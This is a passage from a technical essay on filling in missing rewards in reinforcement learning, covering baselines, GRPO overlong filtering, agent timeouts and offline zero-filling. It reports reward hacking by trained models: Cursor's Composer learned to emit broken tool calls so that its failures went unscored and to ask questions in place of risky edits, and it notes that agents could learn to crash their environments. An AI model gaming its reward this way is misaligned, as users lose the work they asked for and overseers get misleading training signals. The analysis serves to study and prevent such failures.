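In the example, m = (0.2 − 0.7)/0.9, or about −0.56, so c = 0 gives +0.05 and c = −1 gives −0.04, as in the table. The baseline doesn't appear in the formula because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the expected update. But if the designer drops samples, the change becomes π(1 − π)(b − m), where b is the baseline, so a number that programmers usually choose only to reduce noise determines which way the policy moves.

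The drift disappears if the baseline b equals m, the average of the observed rewards on that same task. Successes then have an advantage of about 1.56 and failures about −0.44. Weighted by how often they occur, these cancel, so the broken call's logit doesn't change. Its probability can still shift slightly as the other two logits move. In the three-outcome example, it rises from 10% to at most about 12%, then falls as successes come to dominate.

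To calculate such an average, the designer needs several attempts at the same task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which the model attempts each problem several times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the computing infrastructure, explains in the Sequoia interview that a simulation might make 16 or 128 attempts at one prompt, while live use gives only one. A designer could train a second network to predict the average reward for each request, but its errors would bring back some of the drift. Cursor has not said what baseline, if any, it uses in live training.

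The simplest alternative is one baseline for all tasks, which fails on a mix of tasks just as an average fill value does. Suppose half the tasks are hard, as above, and half are easy, with the success and failure rates swapped. The average observed reward is then 0. With this as the shared baseline, the expected change in the broken call's logit is again +0.05 on hard tasks, but −0.05 on easy ones. These changes cancel at first, so a programmer who watched only the total number of broken calls would not notice the problem.

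A shared average can also make the problem spread. Suppose there are equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and training affects only whether the model attempts them. The average rewards are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the shared baseline is 0, so the model learns to break its calls on the 20% and 40% tasks. Those tasks then disappear from the average, and the baseline rises to 0.4. The 60% tasks are now below the baseline, so the model learns to break its calls on them too. It ends up attempting only the easiest quarter of the tasks, with a recorded success rate of 80%, though it could have solved half of all the tasks by attempting them all. With a fixed fill value of 0, it would have kept attempting the 60% and 80% tasks.

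### Which errors count as failures

With a fill value of −1, an invalid tool call still ties with a proper attempt on a task that the model always fails. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, avoid this tie when they train a model to search the web for answers. An invalid tool call ends the attempt immediately and earns a negative reward, so it always scores below a wrong answer in the correct format, which earns 0. They exclude attempts that run out of space from the policy update.

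A penalty is only fair if the model caused the error. Heule and Katz sort failed tool calls by cause when they monitor Cursor's agent. Some calls have invalid arguments, which is the model's mistake, while others fail because an outside company's search service is down or because the user pressed stop. Scoring an outage as a failure would teach the model to search less. Dropping calls that fail because of an outage is reasonable, since the model can't control the outage and the failure says little about the quality of its work. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *iCoder-27B*, similarly leave out attempts that the test system could not judge, for a model that writes code for chips and graphics processors. Scoring those attempts zero would penalize the affected family of tasks for a fault in the tests.

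Timeouts are harder to classify. Heule and Katz point out that a text search may time out because the search tool is slow, or because the model wrote an inefficient query for a very large codebase. If a designer drops every timeout, the model can learn to write slow queries for the same reason that Composer learned to write broken calls. A designer can safely drop only errors that the model can't cause, and can't always identify them from the error message.

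Even a negative label may have little effect in a long session, because one broken tool call among hundreds barely changes a reward for the whole session. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a way to correct the faulty step directly. If the model calls a tool that isn't available, the training software inserts a hint at that point in the text, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid tool. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that step only. This correction doesn't use a reward for the broken call, so it doesn't need a fill value, but someone still has to detect the error and write a suitable hint.

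### Questions in place of edits

Cursor's second failure involved valid replies. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edits to penalize. Composer therefore learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit would have been risky. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what they call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have kept falling "precipitously" without intervention. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate. They chart the fall without giving figures and don't say what they changed.

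A fixed fill value doesn't fully explain why editing would keep falling without leveling off. If good edits earned +1, bad ones −1 and questions 0, editing would decline only until the remaining edits all had a better than even chance of being good. A continued fall has at least two possible explanations. The edit part of the reward might have subtracted points for bad edits but added none for good ones, which would make 0 the best available score and a question the best reply to every request. Or Cursor might have dropped the replies without edits and used a baseline averaged over the rest. The baseline would then have risen as the riskiest edits disappeared, and the next riskiest would have scored below it. Both explanations are guesses, but a designer could tell them apart by checking whether the average edit reward was negative from the start or fell below the baseline only as the baseline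 rose.

Penalizing questions the way broken calls were penalized would have done harm. A low score is accurate for a broken call, which is useless to the user, but a question can save an hour of work on the wrong feature. A model that lost a point for every question would learn to guess what the user meant. Cursor tests for errors in both directions. The Composer 2 report mentions one evaluation of how the model handles ambiguous requests and another of whether it leaves the code alone when the user only wanted an answer. Robinson notes that users also differ in how often they want the agent to ask.

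In principle, the value of a question becomes clear later in the conversation. If the user answers and the next edit is good, the question should get some of that edit's reward. If the user replies impatiently that the request was already clear, it should get a low score. A return calculated over several turns would capture both cases, whereas a reward based on one reply at a time is set to 0 when the outcome isn't known yet.

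Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to exploit its reward undetected, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done, and each exploit becomes a bug report. This is a fair point about the second failure, which Cursor caught. But a complaint can correct the model only if it affects the reward. When Cursor discarded an example with a broken call, it presumably discarded the user's complaint too, so users might have complained every time without affecting any update.

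### A zero chosen on purpose

Cursor had already used a reward of zero successfully in Tab, its autocomplete model, which predicts a programmer's next change as they type. The user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and keep typing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and many come when nobody could guess what the user will do next. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

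Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If the user would accept with probability p, a suggestion earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so it beats showing nothing when p is above 25%. This is the exam rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with t = 0.25 and every score multiplied by 0.75. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes into account, among other things, the size of the suggestion.

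When no suggestion is shown, the user has nothing to accept or reject, so here too there is no reaction. The zero reward in this case is a baseline, not a substitute for a score the user would have given. Cursor decided how many rejected suggestions it would tolerate for each accepted one and set the rewards for acceptance and rejection around zero to match. A broken tool call is different because the user asked for something and didn't get it, so the failure has a value even if no one records it.

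The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Jain doesn't compare the new model with one trained in the same way on different rewards, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from the zero reward.

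Jain's update formula has no baseline, so a sample with a reward of 0 contributes nothing to it. Deleting all the samples in which Tab showed nothing would therefore leave the expected direction of training unchanged. The deletion would become a mistake if someone later added a baseline to reduce noise. Suppose users accept 40% of the suggestions they see, which makes the average reward of a shown suggestion 0.15. With this average as the baseline, deleting the samples would have the same effect as giving them a reward of 0.15 instead of 0. The model would learn to withhold any suggestion with less than a 40% chance of acceptance, and this threshold would keep rising as weaker suggestions dropped out of the average.

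## Language-model answers cut off at the length limit

Composer lost its score on some tasks by writing broken tool calls, but a model can also lose its score by reaching a length limit. A model that reasons at length writes out its working, often for thousands of tokens, and puts the final answer at the end. On a math problem, a checking program compares that answer with the known solution and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0. The designer also sets a maximum length, because long answers make training slow and expensive. If the model reaches the maximum while it is still working, generation stops and the checker has no answer to compare.

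Whether a cut-off answer counts as a missing reward depends on the task. If the task is to answer within 8,000 tokens, the model has failed and 0 is the correct score. But designers often use a short limit only to save time early in training, and later let the model write four times as much. In that case, they want to know whether the answer would have been right with more room, which nobody has observed.

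### Eight answers to one prompt

A designer can score a cut-off answer as a failure, drop it (called overlong filtering), or add a length penalty that starts before the limit and grows with each additional token.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

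advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which three are correct, two are wrong and three hit the length limit. If the designer scores the cut-off answers 0, the group has three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. If the designer removes them from the group, five answers remain, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.490. The designer can also compute the mean and standard deviation from all eight answers but leave the cut-off ones out of the loss, the quantity that the update minimizes.

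| Treatment of the cut-off answers | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failure | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Drop from the loss and the group statistics | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Drop from the loss only | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a shortcut formula for these numbers in *Explore More, Drift Less*. If k of n answers succeed, each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(n − k)). A success therefore gets more weight when it is rare, and scoring the cut-off answers 0 makes success look rarer. It also means a wrong answer is penalized less, because it shares its low score with the three cut-off answers.

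The advantages in the last row no longer cancel. The five finished answers have an average advantage of about +0.46, so the update makes finishing more likely, even though the cut-off answers contribute nothing.

### The pressure to finish

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's score on a prompt into two factors, the chance p that an answer finishes within the limit and the accuracy a of finished answers. If cut-off answers score 0, the average reward is p × a. In the group of eight, this is 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8. The model can raise the average reward by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes.

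As with Composer's broken calls, the pressure to finish depends on a − c, the gap between the average reward for a finished answer and the fill value. Scoring cut-off answers as failures sets c to 0, so the pressure in the example is 0.6. Dropping them amounts to setting c to the baseline. If the designer drops them only from the loss, the baseline is 0.375 and the pressure is 0.225. If the designer also drops them from the group statistics, the baseline is 0.6 and there is no pressure. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the whole update for a prompt but doesn't change these proportions.

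If cut-off answers are dropped from both the loss and the statistics, and nothing else pushes the model to finish, the update favors whatever makes finished answers more accurate, regardless of how many finish. Suppose checking its work once more would raise the accuracy of the model's finished answers from 60% to 70%, but lower the share of answers that finish from 62.5% to 50%. The share of all answers that are correct and within the limit would fall from 37.5% to 35%. Scoring cut-off answers as failures would therefore discourage the extra check, while dropping them would encourage it. If shorter answers were more accurate, dropping cut-off answers would instead make the model's answers shorter.

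He et al. observed the first pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on math problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 16 answers per prompt. In a run that scored cut-off answers 0, about 40% of answers hit the limit at the start of training. Overall accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because more answers finished. Meanwhile, the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply, and it only later began to recover. Part of this fall may be harmless, since the answers that newly finished were probably for harder problems.

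He and colleagues then compared all three methods in the table above. When they dropped cut-off answers from both the loss and the statistics, the accuracy of finished answers rose, but overall accuracy fell and the share of cut-off answers kept growing. They call this "a form of reward hacking". Dropping cut-off answers from the loss alone gave results in between, as the formula predicts.

The main test by He et al. was whether dropping cut-off answers improved accuracy once the model had enough room. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of 32K tokens, all three versions reached the same accuracy. Scoring cut-off answers 0 also made answers more concise. In the first training stage of the team's own math model, it cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy. When they raised the limit in later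 stages, answer length and accuracy both rose again, so the early pressure to be brief had done no lasting damage. They did not use dropping in their final recipe.

### Gains from filtering and from a graded penalty

Two months earlier, *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, had reached the opposite conclusion. *DAPO* argued that punishing cut-off answers adds noise, because the model can lose points for sound reasoning that is merely long. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length, with 16 answers per prompt. Dropping cut-off answers from the loss stabilized training and raised the AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 attempts, from 30% to 36%.

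The team then added a graded penalty. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing. The penalty then grows linearly over the next 4,096 tokens, reaching one point at 20,480, where generation stops. Since a correct answer earns +1 and any other −1, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one of 20,480 tokens scores 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer. The extra room also helps with missing rewards, because the checker can score a finished answer of 17,000 tokens that a hard limit of 16,384 would have cut off.

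The ablation, which measures the effect of each technique by adding them one after another, gave these scores:

| Added technique | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| Dropping cut-off answers | 36 |
| Looser cap on increases in a token's probability | 38 |
| Graded length penalty | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 |
| Discarding prompts with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

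Because the techniques were added one after another, the results don't show what each would achieve alone. Dropping cut-off answers came first, when plain GRPO was still unstable, and might have added less than 6 points if it had come after the other techniques. The graded penalty's 3-point gain is less than the 3.3 points each exam problem is worth.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the shape of the length penalty matters much. It compared a plain cut-off with zero reward against several more elaborate penalties, all using the same improved training algorithm. The penalties gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none of the elaborate ones produced answers both shorter and more accurate than the plain cut-off could. The plain cut-off also took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the limit.

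### Short limits, long limits and loops

The effect of dropping seems to depend on the length limit. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared dropping with a negative reward at four successive limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on math. At each limit, both versions started from the same model. With 8K tokens, about 30% of answers hit the limit at first, and dropping them clearly helped. The gain was smaller at 16K and almost gone at 24K. At 32K, dropping did harm:

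| Test | Dropped, 32K at test time | Penalized, 32K at test time | Dropped, 64K at test time | Penalized, 64K at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small. The paper puts the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1, and a gap of 1.2 could be due to chance. The programming results are stronger evidence, and all eight comparisons favor the penalty. They also count against the idea that dropping cut-off answers prepares a model to write longer ones, since the model trained with the penalty stayed ahead when both could write 64K tokens.

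Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B and its base version. Dropping cut-off answers brought substantial gains with a limit of 8K tokens and much smaller ones at 20K. The researchers also searched backward from the end of each cut-off answer for repeated text. At 20K, many of these answers ended with the model repeating itself without stopping, while at 8K more of them were ordinary reasoning that needed more space.

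Differences in the length limit explain much of the apparent conflict. A score of 0 is wrong for a cut-off answer that would have been right with more room. A short limit cuts off many such answers, so dropping cut-off answers removes many false scores. A long limit mostly cuts off answers that would never have finished, so 0 is nearly always correct and dropping them removes a deserved penalty. In the runs with a 20K limit, the models trained with dropping did write longer answers than those trained without it.

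In the instruction-tuned model, the share of loops among cut-off answers grew during ordinary training but fell and stayed low when cut-off answers were dropped. Liu, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned more accurately when to stop. But the share could also have fallen because more non-repeating answers hit the limit, which would fit the greater length of the answers. Scoring cut-off answers 0 would instead raise the share of loops, because the model would first shorten the sound answers that ran slightly over the limit, leaving more loops among the answers still cut off.

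Some looping answers earn a full reward. The model reaches the right answer but keeps writing until the limit, and the checker finds the answer in the text. The reward is observed, but training on it reinforces the failure to stop. Dropping every answer that reaches the limit also prevents this.

The length limit can't explain every disagreement. He and colleagues found no benefit from dropping cut-off answers at 8K, while Liu, Yang and colleagues found a clear one, and both tested their 7-billion-parameter models with room for 32K tokens. The difficulty of the problems may be one reason. Liu, Yang and colleagues used fairly easy problems at this stage, which a much larger model mostly solved in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, so enough answers remained after dropping. He and colleagues suspect that the growing share of cut-off answers left too few samples in each of their updates.

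*DAPO* also doesn't fit neatly, because its gain from dropping cut-off answers came at a limit of at least 16K tokens, where Liu, Yang and colleagues found only a small gain. Whether a limit is short or long depends on how much a particular model writes, so token counts from different models aren't directly comparable. It would be more useful to know what share of cut-off answers turn out correct when the model is allowed to finish them, which a designer could estimate by letting a small sample run past the limit.

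The table below lists the behavior that each treatment encourages.

| Treatment | Behavior it encourages |
|---|---|
| Score as failure | Brevity, most strongly on prompts where finished answers are usually right |
| Drop from the loss only | Brevity, but less of it as more answers finish |
| Drop from the loss and the statistics | Running on, if longer reasoning makes the finished answers more accurate |
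| Graded penalty | Brevity only in answers that come close to the limit |

Training with a short length limit can improve results when the limit is later raised. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a model at 8K for 1,200 steps, and its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. But when they continued training at 16K, it reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8K stage. They suspect that the short limit forced the model to compress its reasoning, which left it more room for hard problems under the longer limit.

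### Groups in which every answer scores zero

If all the answers to a prompt hit the length limit, giving them the failure value does not train the model to finish. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. Dropping the answers has the same result.

Liu, Dong and colleagues had this problem when they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to give short answers. The model's answers on AIME 2024 averaged 13,241 tokens, but the researchers set the limit at 4,000 and gave cut-off answers a reward of 0. Early in training, all 16 answers to nearly half of the prompts scored 0, mostly because they were too long. The model therefore learned mainly from prompts that it could already solve with short answers.

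To fix this, they discarded any prompt whose answers all scored 0 or all scored 1, and drew new prompts until the batch was full. This is also a form of dropping, but it removes whole prompts, and a discarded prompt can return once the model writes briefly enough to finish some of its answers. Average length fell quickly at first, then rose again as harder prompts came in. Without this step, average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

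A short limit also made the advantages noisier. At the start of training, their average variance was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with 16,000. Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore calculated advantages using the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, which raised accuracy by about 3 points at a similar answer length. With all their changes, answers on five math tests became 69% shorter on average, while the AIME 2024 score went from 55.4% to 55.6%. The recipe worked less well on a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, whose AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers attribute this drop to the public training data.

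Another remedy is to generate more answers per prompt. If the chance of a correct answer within the limit is q, a group of n answers contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5%, Pu and colleagues calculate a probability of 34% with eight answers and 81% with 32. This takes more computing time but keeps the hard prompts in the training set.

### Agents that run out of time

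An agent that repairs software can also run out of tokens, time or turns. However, it leaves behind files that the designer can still test, whereas a math answer that stops halfway usually contains nothing to check.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes training such an agent on real bug reports. A run scored 1 if the agent submitted a repair that passed all the tests, and 0 otherwise. Each run was limited to 90 minutes, 150 turns and 108K tokens. At first, about 20% of runs hit one of these limits without a submission and scored 0. The developers tested the files from these runs and found that 24.3% contained a correct repair. In many cases the agent had kept testing a finished repair or had written tests so strict that its own work could not pass them.

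In SWE-Master, scoring runs that hit a limit as 0 lowered the average reward until training collapsed. Dropping such runs had made training more stable for an earlier coding agent, DeepSWE, but in SWE-Master it also led to falling rewards and collapse. SWE-Master's developers solved the problem by submitting the files automatically when a run hit a limit. If the repair passed the tests, the run received 0.5 instead of 1. Training was then stable, and the share of bugs the agent fixed on a standard test set rose from 57.8% to 61.4%.

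The half reward still gives the agent some reason to submit before the limit. An agent whose repair has a chance q of being correct earns q on average by submitting it. If it keeps working until the limit and its chance rises to q′, it earns 0.5q′ on average, which is better only if the extra work more than doubles the chance. An agent that is at least 50% sure therefore can't gain by running into the limit. The developers also told the agent after every turn how many turns remained, so that it could plan its submission.

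The share of unfinished runs that had in fact succeeded varies widely between tasks. *SWE-Master* found a correct repair in about a quarter of the runs that hit a limit. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how well agents repair faults in running computer services, counted 325 runs that ended without the agent declaring the job done. Only 8 of them, or 2.5%, had repaired the system. These runs were for evaluation, not training, but a fill value of 0 would be nearly correct for training on these tasks.

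Some designers give runs that produce no result a lower reward than failed ones. When Pu and colleagues trained an agent to fix bugs, a repair that failed the tests scored 0, while a time-out, a crash or a missing repair scored −0.2. This ranks a bad attempt above no attempt, much like the penalty for invalid tool calls in *SynPlanResearch-R1*. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make this small difference large. If 12 of 16 runs submit a wrong repair and 4 time out, the wrong repairs have an advantage of +0.58 and the time-outs −1.73, so the update makes wrong repairs more likely. A penalty of −0.01 would give the same advantages, because when a group has only two different rewards, the division cancels the size of the difference between them.

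### Crashed environments

Sometimes a run fails because the computer hosting the task fails. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early training runs for a coding agent. About 16% of the runs had at least one fault in the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty responses for about the next 40 steps. The developers had been adjusting the learning algorithm to stop training from crashing, with little success, but many of the failures came from the sandbox.

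*SWE-Master* drops runs whose sandbox fails to start. Applying a rule like this requires a record of why each run ended. *Rufus-Air* (2026) labels every run to separate completed tasks from exhausted budgets, overfull contexts and execution failures. The label serves the same purpose as the extra column that Wei and colleagues keep for missing rewards.

The cause of a failure is harder to establish when the agent can crash the computer itself. Pu and colleagues trained an agent on AppWorld, where it writes and runs programs to complete everyday tasks such as managing messages and payments. An infinite loop in one of these programs causes a time-out, and a program that uses too much memory can crash the process that runs it. They score a run 0 if the agent caused the failure and drop it if the server did. If they dropped the agent's failures too, it could learn to crash its environment, as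 Composer learned to break its tool calls.

They also drop the server's failures before calculating the group mean and standard deviation. If the three cut-off answers in the group of eight had been server crashes, this would have given correct answers an advantage of +0.82. Dropping the crashes only from the loss would have left the advantage at +1.29, as though the task were harder than it is.

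Before Pu and colleagues stabilized the environment and introduced the rule, similar training runs leveled off at about 47% of test tasks completed. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%. These results don't show how much of the gain came from removing false zeros and how much from losing fewer runs.

The rule relies on the server to identify the cause of each failure, and the server can be wrong. If it wrongly attributes a failure to the agent, the agent gets an undeserved 0. If it wrongly attributes the agent's failure to itself, the run is dropped from the group and the agent looks better than it is. Pu and colleagues didn't record how many runs they dropped. They also didn't repeat the training with all of those runs scored as failures, which would have put an upper bound on the effect of dropping real failures.

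## Robot data without reward labels, filled with zero

In the cases so far, the agent kept acting while it learned, so a bad fill value could teach it to avoid being scored. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and doesn't act until training ends, so what it learns can't change the data it trains on. Each entry in the record is a transition: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Recording a robot at work is easy, but a person may have to watch the recordings to label the rewards. A laboratory can therefore have ten thousand labeled transitions for a task and a million unlabeled ones, some of them from robots doing something else.

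Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose giving every unlabeled transition a reward of zero and training on the whole record. They shift the reward scale if necessary so that zero is the lowest reward the task can give, which makes it a failure value. In most of their tasks a success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the method counts every unlabeled success as a failure. This can make a good action look bad, but it can't make a bad action look better than it is. In the gridworld, zeros did make bad actions look better, because they hid penalties of −10.

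### Reward bias against sampling error

An offline agent can't try an action to learn its value. If it overestimates the value of an unrecorded action, it will choose that action, and no new data will correct the mistake. Pessimistic offline algorithms therefore either lower the estimated values (Q-values) of unrecorded actions, as conservative Q-learning (CQL) does, or keep the policy close to the recorded behavior. Yu and colleagues mostly use CQL.

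Unlabeled transitions help because they show where more actions lead, even if their rewards are wrong. Yu and colleagues weigh this benefit against the harm from wrong rewards in a performance bound. Let β be the average behavior in the combined record, π the policy learned from it, and J the true return of a policy. With high probability,

J(π) ≥ J(β) − reward bias − sampling error + improvement.

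The improvement term is a minimum for the gain that the algorithm achieves on the record itself. The sampling error comes from having too few transitions. It is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions from each state. The reward bias is

1/(1 − γ) × Σ (d_β − d_π) × (1 − f) × r,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Here r is the true reward, f is the share of transitions with a label, and d_β and d_π are how often each policy takes that action in that state. Filling with zero turns an average reward of r into fr, so (1 − f)r is the amount lost. The bias is harmful when the losses fall mainly on actions that π takes less often than β, since the zeros may have driven π away from good actions.

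If the labeled transitions are a random sample of the record, f is the same everywhere. The bias is then (1 − f) × (J(β) − J(π)), measured on the record, which is negative whenever π is better than β, so the wrong rewards do not worsen the bound. Any fixed fill value leaves the best action unchanged when every action is missing the same share of its rewards.

However, if only 1% of transitions have labels, zero-filling makes the average reward a hundred times smaller, while the algorithm's penalty for departing from the recorded data stays the same. This has the same effect as keeping the rewards and multiplying the penalty by 100, so the policy will imitate the data more closely unless the designer lowers the penalty.

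Long tasks gain the most from extra data because the bound multiplies sampling error by a much larger factor than reward bias. At γ = 0.99, the factors are 9,900 and 100. But the bound starts from J(β), which falls when the unlabeled data come from a poor policy, so adding such data can also weaken the guarantee.

### A hopping robot

Yu and colleagues tested these trade-offs on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. They used 10,000 labeled transitions and about a million unlabeled ones, which came from an expert policy, a mediocre ("medium") one or a random one. Scores are averages over ten training runs, where 0 corresponds roughly to random behavior and 100 to an expert. The last column shows the algorithm's score when the unlabeled transitions received their true rewards.

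| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zero-filling | Zero-filling, reweighted | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
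| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero-filling beat training on the labeled data alone in five of the seven settings. The gains were largest when the unlabeled data were better than the labeled data, even though the zeros were then furthest from the true rewards. A pessimistic algorithm stays close to the behavior in its data, so adding a million expert transitions moves it towards expert behavior whatever their reward labels.

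The two losses have different causes. With labeled expert data and unlabeled medium data, using the true rewards worked no better than using zeros, so the extra data itself caused the loss. With labeled medium data and unlabeled random data, the zeros caused the loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that the random data added neither good behavior nor much coverage in this setting, but adding it raised the score by about 10 points with true rewards and lowered it by about 19 with zeros.

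To reduce such losses, Yu and colleagues give some unlabeled transitions more weight than others. They calculate that the reward bias is smallest when the combined data contain each state-action pair in proportion to √(d_L × d_π), where d_L is the pair's frequency in the labeled data and d_π is its frequency under the learned policy. This favors behavior that is common in both. Because these frequencies are hard to compute, in practice they use conservative data sharing, which compares each unlabeled transition's Q-value with the median Q-value of the labeled ones and gives more weight to transitions with higher values. The unlabeled transitions still have zero reward, but one can have a high Q-value if it leads to a good state. With medium-quality labeled data and random unlabeled data, reweighting raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2, compared with 28.7 from labeled data alone.

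The amount of unlabeled data also matters. With random labeled data and only 10,000 unlabeled expert transitions, zero-filling scored 10.0, hardly more than the labeled data alone. True rewards raised the score to 71.9, so the smaller dataset contained enough to learn from, but only with correct labels. With 100,000 unlabeled transitions, zero-filling scored 81.8, so correct labels mattered much less.

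Zero-filling can also hurt performance when labels are plentiful. Yu and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a door, using 152,000 labeled transitions of mixed quality. The arm succeeded 14.8% of the time when trained on these alone. When they added unlabeled data with rewards set to zero, it never succeeded, but with reweighting as well, it succeeded 30.0% of the time.

### Mazes, doors and drawers

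Zero-filling brought large gains in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. Yu and colleagues labeled 10,000 expert transitions and left a large set of other walks unlabeled. The reward predictor in the table was fitted to the labeled transitions. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Maze | Labeled data only | Zero-filling | Reward predictor | True rewards |
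|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Large | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

This task suits zero-filling. The labeled walks show where the goal is, and the unlabeled ones show how to get around the rest of the maze. Q-learning can combine the two kinds of data because a step with a reward of zero still has a high Q-value if it leads towards the goal. The gain was much smaller when the robot learned several goals at once and reused data from the other goals, from 21.6% to 26.5% in the medium mazes and from 13.3% to 14.2% in the large ones, with wide margins of error.

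Yu and colleagues also trained a robot arm on four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, they combined its own labeled data with unlabeled recordings borrowed from the other three. The table gives success rates over six training runs and the share of the borrowed data that a perfect labeler would have marked as successful.

| Task | Labeled data only | Zero-filling | Reward predictor | True successes in the borrowed data |
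|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 14.5% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Close door | 4.0% | 12.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Open drawer | 16.0% | 61.8% | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| Close drawer | 99.0% | 99.6% | 50.3% | 91.6% |
| Average | 33.4% | 56.4% | 41.0% | 59.5% |

The paper prints the 47.4% next to a second entry for drawer opening, but it presumably belongs to door opening.

Yu and colleagues stress that the method worked even though about 60% of the borrowed data were successes, which made more than half of the zeros wrong. The results for individual tasks support this less well than the average does. For drawer opening, almost all the zeros were correct. For drawer closing, the labeled data alone gave 99.0%, which left little room to improve. For door closing, where almost every zero was wrong, zero-filling did badly and the reward predictor was nearly perfect. The high share of successes in the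 closing tasks is also partly accidental, because the door and the drawer start out closed in the recordings of other tasks. Only door opening had both a large gain and many wrong zeros.

Still, correct zeros alone don't make the method work. In another test, Yu and colleagues filtered the borrowed data to contain 5%, 50% or 90% successes. The average success rate after zero-filling was 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4% respectively. The method did worst with 5% successes, when 95% of the zeros were correct, presumably because the recordings then contained little behavior worth copying. Filtering also changes the amount of data, which may explain some of the difference.

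In a fourth set of tasks, a simulated walker earned a finely graded reward at every step instead of 0 or 1, and the fill value was the lowest reward in the task's own data. Filling in this minimum gave an average return of 797, compared with 927 for the labeled data alone. Using the borrowed data's true rewards gave 781, so the borrowed data were again a bigger problem than their labels. Reweighting raised the return to 1,029.

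### Why a reward predictor can do worse

In Parisi and colleagues' gridworlds, using a reward model was the only rule that worked with every monitor. But the agent there could return to a cell and check its reward. An offline agent has to generalize from a few labels to situations they don't cover, and it can't check the result.

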